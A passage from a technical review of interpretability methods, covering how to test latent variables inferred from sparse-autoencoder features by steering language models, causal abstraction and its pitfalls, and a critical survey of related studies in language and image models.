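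Duan tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to other directions and how strongly it points at particular output words. For features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.56 and 0.63 in the other three models. The table uses new texts to compare the features Duan predicted would be clean with those predicted to be messy.

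| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Side effects, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions helped, but on different measures in different models. The differences in side effects are convincing for Llama and weaker for GPT-2 and Gemma, and the differences in stability are clear only for GPT-2 and Pythia. The best single predictor also varied, so a researcher would have to refit the method for each network and SAE.

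A latent variable with one meaning should have a recognisable effect across many texts, but the effects of individual features had low stability in the two larger models. Features in Llama scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means that the effect always lies along the same line. An experiment can directly measure whether a group of child features is more consistent than its members.

### A protocol for testing one variable

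Experimenters should write down their predictions before intervening. For $Z_1$, these could be that turning it on makes the network write more legal wording and more obligations without changing the language of the text. The predictions should include the rates from the fitted model and an effect size below which the test has failed. Without them, almost any change in the output can look like something a "legal text" variable might do.

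The experiment should turn $Z_1$ on in texts where it is probably off and off in texts where it is probably on, because turning on a variable that is already on can hide a real effect. Turning $Z_1$ off should reduce the firing rate of feature 2 in the continuations to 26% if the network follows the arrow from legal status to obligations, and leave it at 74% if the edit doesn't affect obligations.

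Testing several intervention strengths is better than testing one. Menon and colleagues used ten evenly spaced values, from the negative to the positive of the highest activation that a feature reached in 1,280 sequences. A ReLU feature is never negative without intervention, so the lower half of this range tests unnatural activations. For a latent variable, $\alpha$ could run from 0 to 1.5, with the effect growing steadily at first and levelling off once the network processes the text as fully legal. An effect that appears only at $\alpha=5$ would suggest a dormant pathway or general damage.

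The choice of dose can also bias the result. Jørgensen and Hansen tried doses from 100 to 575 on AxBench, which rates steered answers on fluency, instruction following and inclusion of the intended concept. They picked the best dose separately for each feature, but scored it on answers not used to choose it. With carefully selected and labelled features, SAE steering came close to fine-tuning the model, but still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. The fitted difference $\Delta_{jk}$ gives a latent variable a natural dose, $\alpha=1$, so its main test does not need a search over doses.

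Output probabilities are often more informative than the words the network outputs. Makelov and colleagues measure the difference in log-probability between the two candidate names, because this can detect a consistent effect too small to change the answer. For obligations, one could compare the log-probabilities of "shall" and "may" where either word fits.

The same effect should not arise from simpler edits. Three comparisons cover the main alternatives.

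| Comparison edit | What it means if it works equally well |
|---|---|
| Random groups with the same number of features and the same total length of edit | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| The strongest child feature alone, at the same length | Grouping the features adds nothing |
| The difference between average activations with $Z_1$ on and off | The choice of SAE features adds nothing |

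Length here means the length of the whole vector added to $h$. If three directions are at right angles to each other and each has $\Delta_{jk}=2$, the length is $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.5, so the single child feature should also get a push of 3.5. The random groups should have similar firing rates and similarly crowded directions, since Duan's results connect such statistics with side effects. If the real group were no different from 99 random groups, it would have a larger effect than all of them about 1% of the time.

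The difference of means needs care when the latent variables are correlated. Write $u_1$ for the average change in the activation due to legal status and $u_2$ for the change due to an obligation. Obligations appear in 80% of legal texts and 20% of the others, so subtracting the two averages gives

$$u_1+(0.8-0.2)\,u_2=u_1+0.6\,u_2 .$$

Adding this vector pushes the network directly towards obligations, even if the network's record of legal status does not influence them. One can remove the second term by comparing legal and non-legal texts separately among texts with obligations and texts without them, then averaging the two differences.

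The final test should use new prompts, preferably from a source not used to train the SAE, fit DCRL or choose the dose. Contracts and emails would be a harder and more useful test if the first texts all came from websites.

### Reading the outcomes in the six-feature example

An edit to $Z_1$ is evidence about the arrow between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ only if it changes how the network handles legal status, for instance by making it produce more legal wording. Likewise, an edit to $Z_2$ must change how the network handles obligations. Once both edits work, the interpretation depends on whether editing $Z_1$ also changes the handling of obligations and whether editing $Z_2$ also changes the handling of legal status.

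| Editing $Z_1$ changes obligations | Editing $Z_2$ changes legal status | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The network uses legal status to handle obligations, as $Z_1\to Z_2$ suggests |
| No | Yes | The influence runs the other way |
| Yes | Yes | Each estimate influences the other, or the edits are not selective |
| No | No | The link is in the texts or in earlier layers, or the network has compensated |

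If both properties change, checking a third, such as language or topic, can help to decide between the explanations. Edits that also change the third property are probably not selective. Edits that change only legal status and obligations, in the predicted amounts, make mutual influence more plausible. If the influence is mutual, the acyclic graph that DCRL fitted to the texts describes the network's computation poorly, though it may still describe the texts well.

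The size of the change also matters. If turning $Z_1$ on in non-legal texts raises the firing rate of feature 2 only from 26% to 31%, the direction of the change is consistent with the arrow from $Z_1$ to feature 2, but the increase is much smaller than predicted. Later layers may respond only weakly to these features, or the edit may have changed only part of the network's representation of legal status.

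A null result is the hardest to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the edit. In GPT-2 Small, the known mechanism for completing sentences about Mary and John includes attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Makelov and colleagues' diagram of the mechanism also includes several "backup" heads that can do the same. If an edit disables the main heads and the backup heads copy the name instead, the output barely changes, even though the main heads normally copy it.

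Later layers can also compensate for an edit at one position by reading legal status from the activations at earlier positions. Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token when steering, while Duan edits only the last. Editing every position prevents this, but information about legal status may remain in the reconstruction error or in features that DCRL did not assign to $Z_1$.

Makelov and colleagues test whether the SAE misses information that the network could use for the task. They replace the activation with its average over all prompts plus the SAE's reconstruction error, which removes the prompt-specific information that the dictionary captured. If the network can still do the task, enough information remains outside the dictionary that a failed feature edit is uninformative. They also test whether the reconstruction alone is sufficient for the task.

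Replacing the full activations with those from a legal text is a positive control. If this changes the writing and editing the child features does not, the layer matters but the group of child features leaves out the relevant part of the activations. If the full replacement has no effect, the researcher is probably working at the wrong layer.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal standard for claims that a network carries out a simpler causal process. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the researcher writes the process as a graph from the input through inner variables to the output, and assigns each inner variable to a part of the network. The process is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the process always has the same result as changing the corresponding part of the network.

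Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Take the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Here it is the second, so the algorithm outputs the first name. If we replace the variable's value with its value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The network passes the test if copying the corresponding part of its activation from the other sentence also makes it predict "Kristi". The share of held-out cases that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

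Distributed alignment search finds the part of an activation that corresponds to a variable in an algorithm. It trains a rotation of the activation so that, after swapping a few of the rotated coordinates, the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. Unlike DCRL, it needs the algorithm and its variables in advance, and it uses the outputs to locate those variables.

Causal abstraction requires a prediction about the network's output, which a fitted DCRL model does not provide. A researcher has to add one, for example that the network prefers "shall" to "may" when $Z_2$ is on. Sutter and colleagues also consider only deterministic processes, whereas setting $Z_1=1$ in DCRL turns $Z_2$ on in only 80% of texts. The natural adaptation is to compare rates over many texts instead of requiring the same answer in each.

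*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and variables in language models, uses interchange interventions on tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about two names. It compares SAE features, principal components, single entries of the activation, and distributed alignment search, and includes only combinations of model and task where the model is right at least 75% of the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the contest for locating variables. It submitted two methods and improved substantially on earlier results by using low-dimensional and nonlinear maps.

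Mueller and colleagues interpret this benchmark and similar ones as showing that SAEs generally do worse than simple supervised methods such as classifiers and differences of means. But Makelov and colleagues found that some newer SAEs, when trained on the task's own data, could edit names about as effectively as supervised features. In all these tests the researcher knows the variable beforehand, so the tests measure how well a method finds a given variable. They don't show whether a variable inferred from features corresponds to anything.

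The competition also included RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. *HyperDAS* (2025), which automates the search for such variables, describes RAVEL's two scores. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. For example, an edit that makes the network place Paris in Japan but still in Europe does well on both.

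This is a sensible test of whether a method can separate attributes, but it would count the effect of a real arrow as an error. If a network used a city's country to work out its continent, changing Paris's country to one in Asia should also change its continent to Asia. In a latent graph, the arrows determine which variables should change, so a change in $Z_2$ after an edit to $Z_1$ may be a success or a side effect, depending on the written prediction.

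### When the map is too flexible

Sutter and colleagues show that the standard depends heavily on restricting the map between the network and the algorithm. They prove that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then do the algorithm's computation itself, by recovering the whole input from the activation, working out what the algorithm would output after a swap, and returning an activation that produces that output.

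Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. They trained nonlinear maps for the algorithm about the two names on Pythia models of four sizes, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy even on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the network was fully trained, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the network's performance.

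The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs, although the maps in these experiments did work on held-out examples. The result also means that the higher scores of nonlinear maps in the competition are weaker evidence than the same scores would be from linear maps, which are less flexible. This is true even though the private test sentences contain names that do not appear in the public data, which makes memorising harder.

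Restricting the maps to linear ones solves the problem only if networks store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though it notes nonlinear examples in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Sutter and colleagues count the work of Engels and colleagues as evidence for nonlinear encoding, whereas *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes those findings as linear features with several dimensions.

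The edit to a group of child features is much less exposed to this problem. It is a fixed sum of decoder directions, and neither the directions nor their weights depend on how the network responds to the edit. It is therefore unlikely to supply the computation itself, provided the researcher also fixes the layer, the firing threshold and the dose before looking at the results. A direction trained by distributed alignment search is a useful comparison. If editing along the trained direction changes obligations on new prompts and editing the child features does not, the network probably has a usable record of legal status that the inferred latent variable does not capture.

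## What studies of language models have found

No published study appears to have fitted DCRL, or a close relative with discrete latent variables and a latent graph, to a language model's features and then intervened on the result. Zhang and colleagues list text among the kinds of data that causal representation learning is meant for, but their experiments use exam times and pictures. The closest studies carry out part of the procedure. Some look for a graph in a model's activations, one looks for variables that explain a behaviour, and one adds an inferred variable to the model so that a researcher can set it. All the variables inferred in these studies are continuous, and learned codebooks, which are discrete, have no latent graph.

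### Graphs drawn directly between features

The quickest way to get a graph is to leave out the hidden variables and look for arrows between the SAE features. Meherab and Mohammad (2026) do this for reasoning tasks and call the result a Causal Concept Graph. They train an SAE on activations from reasoning inputs, with about 5.1% of the features active at a time. They give the table of feature strengths to a graph learner based on DAGMA, which finds an acyclic graph by continuous optimisation, whereas GES adds and deletes arrows one at a time. The graphs contain 5–6% of the possible arrows.

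A sparse graph is easier to read, but its sparsity is not evidence that the arrows are right, because it depends partly on how heavily the learner penalises arrows. Leaving out the hidden variables can also make a graph need more arrows. In the six-feature example, features 1, 3 and 5 fire together because a text is legal. Knowing whether feature 3 fires does not make features 1 and 5 independent, since each still carries some information about whether the text is legal. No two of the six features become independent, whichever of the others we take into account. An exact acyclic graph over the features alone therefore needs all 15 possible arrows, while DCRL needs seven: six from the latent variables to the features and one between the latent variables.

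A learner that penalises arrows would delete many of the 15 and keep the most useful. The remaining arrows could be mistaken for evidence of which features affect which, even though no feature affects any other and the model would fit the data just as well with the features in any order.

Interventions can expose such arrows. Meherab and Mohammad introduce a Causal Fidelity Score, which compares the effects of intervening on features chosen using the graph with those of intervening on random features. The random features need to match the chosen ones in firing rate and strength, because a feature that fires often or strongly can have both many arrows and large effects.

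### Arrows from one token to later ones

DCRL treats the rows of its table as independent, so it makes no use of the order of the tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use that order as a source of information. They assume that the activation $h_t$ at token $t$ is a weighted sum of continuous concepts $z_t$, and that each concept depends on concepts at the same token and at earlier ones:

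$$h_t=Az_t,\qquad z_t=\sum_{\tau>0}B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+Mz_t+\epsilon_t .$$

The columns of $A$ are the concept directions. The matrix $B_\tau$ holds the effects delayed by $\tau$ tokens, $M$ holds the effects within one token, and $\epsilon_t$ is independent noise. The effects within a token must form an acyclic graph. The model learns the concepts and their relations together, so $z_t$ replaces both the SAE features and the latent variables behind them.

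To fit the model, Song and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\hat\epsilon_t\rVert_1+\beta\Big(\sum_\tau\lVert\hat B_\tau\rVert_1+\lVert\hat M\rVert_1\Big),$$

averaged over the training text. The first term is the reconstruction error of an SAE, the second rewards concepts that the model can predict from other concepts, and the third penalises arrows.

They chose a linear model mainly because it takes less compute and memory. Earlier methods for data of this kind allow nonlinear effects but must compute a large table of derivatives at every training step. One of them ran out of memory above 200 variables, and another did not scale beyond 16. The linear method handled up to 1,024 variables and 50 million simulated samples, with an average correlation of about 0.9 between the true and recovered variables. Those samples came from a linear model of the same form,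 so the simulation did not test the method on nonlinear relations.

The preprint took its guarantee of identifiability from a theorem about nonlinear models. The conference version replaces it, because one of that theorem's assumptions cannot hold in a linear model. The new theorem is weaker and leaves the concepts mixed together unless $M$ has some special structure. An example shows why. Suppose concept 1 is "legal" and concept 2 is "obligation", with directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that concept 1 raises concept 2 by half its own strength at the same token. The activation is

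$$h=a_1z_1+a_2z_2=(a_1+0.5\,a_2)\,z_1+a_2\,(z_2-0.5\,z_1).$$

On the right, concept 1 has a new direction that already includes some obligation, and concept 2 is only the obligation that concept 1 does not account for. The arrow within the token is gone, but the activations are exactly the same.

Song and colleagues claim in a corollary that preferring few arrows in $M$ resolves this, provided that every concept with same-token effects has at least one target of its own. The example meets that condition, yet the rewritten model has fewer arrows in $M$ than the true one. Their proof assumes that mixing concepts always adds arrows, but here it removes one. In practice they also penalise delayed arrows, but this does not fix the problem. If 80% of each concept's strength carries over to the next token, the rewriting replaces the same-token arrow of 0.5 with a delayed arrow of 0.4, so the total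 penalty falls. The method can therefore favour a graph with the wrong arrows even when its assumptions hold and the data are unlimited.

### What the arrows looked like in a real model

Song and colleagues trained their model on the activations that Pythia-160M, a small language model, produced on 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Their main examples use 3,072 concepts and delays of up to 20 tokens, keeping only the largest coefficient across delays for each pair of concepts.

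| From | To | Kind | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | Delayed | 0.99 |
| Nationalities ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | Delayed | 0.81 |
| Court citation with volume number | The same with a series index | Same token | 0.23 |
| Markup signals (HTML tags) | Markup content | Same token | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | Same token | 0.02 |

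The delayed arrows connect concepts that follow one another in English. The same-token arrows are weaker, and two of the three link concepts that largely overlap, such as "March" and "March 23, 2000". Feature splitting could produce these two links just as easily as one concept affecting another could.

The concepts scored about as well as the features of two standard SAEs. Their score for automatic explanations was 0.688, compared with 0.679 and 0.682 for the SAEs. Their score for recovering known properties from a few features was 0.674, between the SAEs' scores of 0.656 and 0.714. By these measures, adding relations to the model did little harm to the features, though neither measure tests the relations.

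A separate experiment tested the relations on real texts with known patterns. In American appeal rulings, for example, "APPEALS" typically appears near the beginning and "AFFIRMED" near the end. Song and colleagues took the top pair of concepts in such texts, excluding concepts that also fired on non-legal text, and divided the pair's coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. This ratio was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML and 2.66 for emails. An ordinary SAE followed by a regression of each token's features on earlier ones scored between 0.54 and 0.94.

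This score favours any method that sets most coefficients to zero. If one coefficient out of a million is 0.5 and the rest are exactly zero, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the score is 1,000. If the others instead have random errors of about 0.05, the same coefficient scores 10. Song and colleagues' method penalises coefficients, but the regression, as they describe it, does not. Some of the gap is probably still real, because the regression's score of below 1 means that the known relation did not stand out at all.

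Because both concepts are at the same layer, the arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" can't represent a direct influence within a forward pass. It may reflect how judges write, or something that earlier layers computed. One could test whether the network uses the relation by strengthening "appeals" and checking whether "affirmed" becomes more common in the continuation. Song and colleagues used steering vectors to check that their method recovers concepts, but their main text describes no intervention that tests an arrow.

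### Variables that separate behaviours

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from a particular behaviour and looks for the concepts that matter to it, which a graph over thousands of concepts does not identify. In the paper's running example, a language model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually answers yes for doctors and no for painters, and for occupations in between, such as accountants, it answers yes more often for men. The biographies then fall into four groups according to the probability of a "yes". Moving a biography from the highest group to the lowest means changing the occupation, while moving it between the two middle groups means changing the gender.

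A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two groups if its value must change to move an input from one group to the other, and if changing that value is enough for some inputs. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept meets this definition for at least one pair of groups. They also assume that the groups' log-probabilities are weighted sums of the concepts, up to a shared constant.

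Their method trains a small encoder $\tau$ that reduces the model's final-layer activation to a few continuous coordinates. A simple classifier has to predict the group from these coordinates. A second training term, for groups $k$ and $l$, is

$$\min_{i,j}\ \lVert \tau(h_j)-\tau(h_i)-\delta_{kl}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_i$ comes from group $k$, $h_j$ comes from group $l$, and $\delta_{kl}$ has only one entry that is not zero. The term is small if at least one sampled pair of inputs differs in a single coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, this recovers the concepts up to their order and scale. The method needs no labels for gender or occupation, but it does need the behaviour groups. It does not infer a graph between the concepts.

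In the main test, Goyal and colleagues used real biographies and activations but simulated the answers. They generated the probability of a "yes" from each person's recorded gender and occupation, then checked whether the method found those two variables in the activations. They scored how well each coordinate matched a single variable, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Model | With the one-coordinate term | Predicting the group without it |
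|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The classifier alone kept most of the relevant information but mixed the two variables in both coordinates. The extra term separated the variables, at least when the answers were constructed to satisfy the assumption. The experiment does not show how often a language model's real answers satisfy this assumption.

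Goyal and colleagues also tried SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. The two features that best predicted the group scored at most 0.49 at any layer. Even when they used the true labels to pick the best feature for gender and the best for occupation, the highest score was 0.76. When they kept enough features to predict the group well, the score never exceeded 0.46, as we would expect if a concept is spread over several features that also respond to other things. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, because they weren't trained to predict the groups. But it suggests that someone building a table for DCRL should not expect to find one feature for each concept.

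In their last experiment, Goyal and colleagues studied real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted prompts into three groups by the probability of a refusal and trained two coordinates. In a plot, harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only sound harmful formed clusters lined up with the axes. They interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. However, the training term encourages groups that differ along one axis, which makes the alignment weaker evidence.

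A differentiating concept is defined in terms of the effects of changing it, but these experiments never change one inside the network. Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. The encoder maps thousands of numbers to two, so many different edits to the activation would change the harmfulness coordinate by the same amount. Steering would require choosing among these edits, which could have very different effects on the answer.

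### A variable built into the model

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, avoid having to find the right place for an edit by giving the network a new input for the variable. A model that can solve a problem in several ways has a distribution of answers $p(y\mid x)$ that mixes all of them. They rewrite it as

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\int r(z\mid x)\,g(y\mid x,z)\,dz .$$

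A router $r$ takes the problem $x$ and samples a continuous strategy variable $z$. A generator $g$ then produces the answer, processing $z$ as if it were an extra token. Both are lightly retrained versions of the original language model. A researcher can also bypass the router and choose $z$ directly.

Training can leave $z$ unused because the generator already writes good answers without it. Suppose there are three equally common strategies, and the first token of an answer reveals which one the model is using. If $z$ recorded the strategy, it would reduce the prediction loss on that token by $\log 3=1.10$. But the standard training objective also penalizes the information that $z$ carries about the answer beyond what the problem reveals, and identifying one strategy of three adds a penalty of 1.10, so the total loss stays the same.

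Altabaa and Lafferty divide the prediction loss by its average under the original model, so explaining all of the uncertainty reduces the loss by 1. They multiply the penalty for recording information by a number $\beta$. In this example, recording the strategy lowers the total loss whenever $\beta$ is below 0.91. They also give more weight to tokens that the original model predicts poorly, because a solution often branches there.

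For the test, the researchers built six kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic task, each with three strategies. One strategy for adding 3, 7, 2 and 8 goes from left to right, reaching 10, then 12, then 20. Another adds 3 + 7 and 2 + 8, then combines the two tens. They first trained Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of strategies, then fitted the router and generator to the models' own answers without strategy labels.

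Researchers drew the latent variable $z$ for one problem, reused it on a related problem, and checked whether both answers followed the same strategy. This is an intervention on an inferred variable because $z$ comes from the first problem instead of the second problem's router. If $z$ had no effect and the three strategies were equally common, the strategies would match a third of the time. With the new objective, reusing $z$ transferred strategies between problems and the answers stayed valid. With the standard objective, the answers also stayed valid, but $z$ did not correspond to the strategies. Giving more weight to the easily predicted tokens instead also weakened the match between $z$ and the strategies.

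The strategies are discrete, and the values of $z$ separated into clusters during training, so a discrete variable might have worked as well. But the same region of $z$ can stand for different strategies in different tasks, and a linear classifier could separate the strategies only when it was given the task.

These tasks are also easier for the method than ordinary text would be, because the problem and strategy together determine the whole solution. The strategy is therefore almost the only thing left for $z$ to explain. In an essay or a proof, the hard-to-predict tokens include names, synonyms and turns of phrase, and $z$ could record those instead. Altabaa and Lafferty leave open how well the method extends to open-ended reasoning. They report each method's best run over several values of $\beta$, which would be hard to identify without strategy labels.

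Linear classifiers could read the strategy from the original model's activations, so the information was present before anyone added $z$. But setting $z$ in the retrained model does not show whether the original model used that information to choose its next step.

### Concept hierarchies in image generators

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, infer a graph of features and edit those features, but in models that generate images from text. These models start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Kong and colleagues trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at steps 899 (mostly noise), 500 and 100 (nearly finished). They then linked features across the steps with the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from conditional independences. In one graph, a feature at step 899 covers a cat's whole face, one at step 500 covers the middle of the face, and separate features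 at step 100 cover the eyes and the mouth.

Steering the whole-face feature changed the shape of the face and the fur pattern, while steering a feature for the eyes changed only the eyes. Kong and colleagues also generated images from 10,000 prompts and switched off the most active SAE feature at one step at a time. The content similarity between the edited and original images, where 1 means identical, was 0.948 for step 899, 0.995 for step 500 and 0.999 for step 100. This fits a hierarchy in which the early features are more general. But any edit at step 899 has more steps left in which to spread, so a random edit of the same size would be a useful comparison.

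Kong and colleagues also used the edits to suppress nudity. On one set of prompts designed to produce it, removing the relevant feature lowered the rate at which a detector found nudity from 98.7% to 0.66%, with little loss of quality on ordinary prompts. Their table shows their method performing best on two of four such benchmarks, although they write that it gives the best results on all four. On the third, it averages 1.05%, compared with 0.70% for an older method, and on the fourth, it scores 2.11%, compared with 0.70% for the best method.

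They also compared edits that took the hierarchy into account with SAE edits that did not. Using the hierarchy kept the image closer to the original when they added a tabby pattern to a cat (0.93 compared with 0.83), but made hardly any difference when they replaced a rock with a tree stump (0.96 and 0.95). This shows that editing a feature at a suitable step can help, but not that the arrows are right.

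The arrows would be easier to test here than in a single layer of a language model, because features at step 899 come before those at step 500. One could test them by switching off the whole-face feature and counting how often the feature for the middle of the face still fires. The main text instead reports changes in the finished images.

Kong and colleagues' edits also don't match their theory. The theory treats a general concept as an effect of its parts, so that wheels, a frame and handlebars together make a bicycle. Intervening on an effect should leave its causes unchanged, but editing the whole face changes the eyes. The edits follow the order in which the model draws the image, from general to specific, so they can't confirm that the parts cause the whole.

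### Which studies intervened on an inferred variable

Most of these interventions change one feature at a time, and it may seem that editing the child features of a latent variable together would be a small further step. Guo and colleagues give a definition that helps to show what such an experiment has to add. If an edit changes the activation $h$ by $\Delta(h)$, its effect on an output $F$, to a first approximation and averaged over prompts, is

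$$E\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\big],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the slope of $F$ in every direction. For the group edit $\sum_{j\in C_k}\Delta_{jk}d_j$, this becomes

$$\sum_{j\in C_k}\Delta_{jk}\,E\big[d_j\cdot\nabla F(h)\big].$$

For small edits, the effect of editing a group of features is the sum of the effects of editing each one. If features 1, 3 and 5 raise the log-probability of "shall" by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 when edited separately, they raise it by 0.06 when edited together. Any three unrelated features with the same separate effects would do the same. A successful group edit is therefore not enough to support $Z_1$ unless the graph's other predictions also hold, and none of the studies in the table tested such predictions from a model with discrete latent variables.

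| Study | Variables | Graph | What the true answer was | Intervention | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meherab and Mohammad | Continuous | Between features | Unknown for a real model | Features chosen from the graph, compared with random ones | Graphs with 5–6% of possible arrows |
| Song and colleagues | Continuous | Within and between tokens | Known in simulations; known patterns in some real texts | Steering vectors, to check concepts but not arrows | Plausible arrows in Pythia-160M |
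| Goyal and colleagues | Continuous | None | Known in simulations and for simulated answers | None inside the network | Gender and occupation separated, 0.80–0.91 |
| Altabaa and Lafferty | Continuous | None | Known for synthetic tasks | Reusing $z$ on another problem | Strategies carried over |
| Kong and colleagues | Continuous | Between features at different steps | Unknown for a real model | Steering or removing features | General features had wider effects on images |

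Of the researchers covered here, only Altabaa and Lafferty set the value of an inferred variable inside a language model and checked that it kept its meaning on new problems. They had to retrain the model to give it that variable. Kong and colleagues, like Meherab and Mohammad, intervened on features that their SAEs had found, not on a hidden variable behind several features. In their main results, Song and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues measured how well a method fits activations or recovers known variables.
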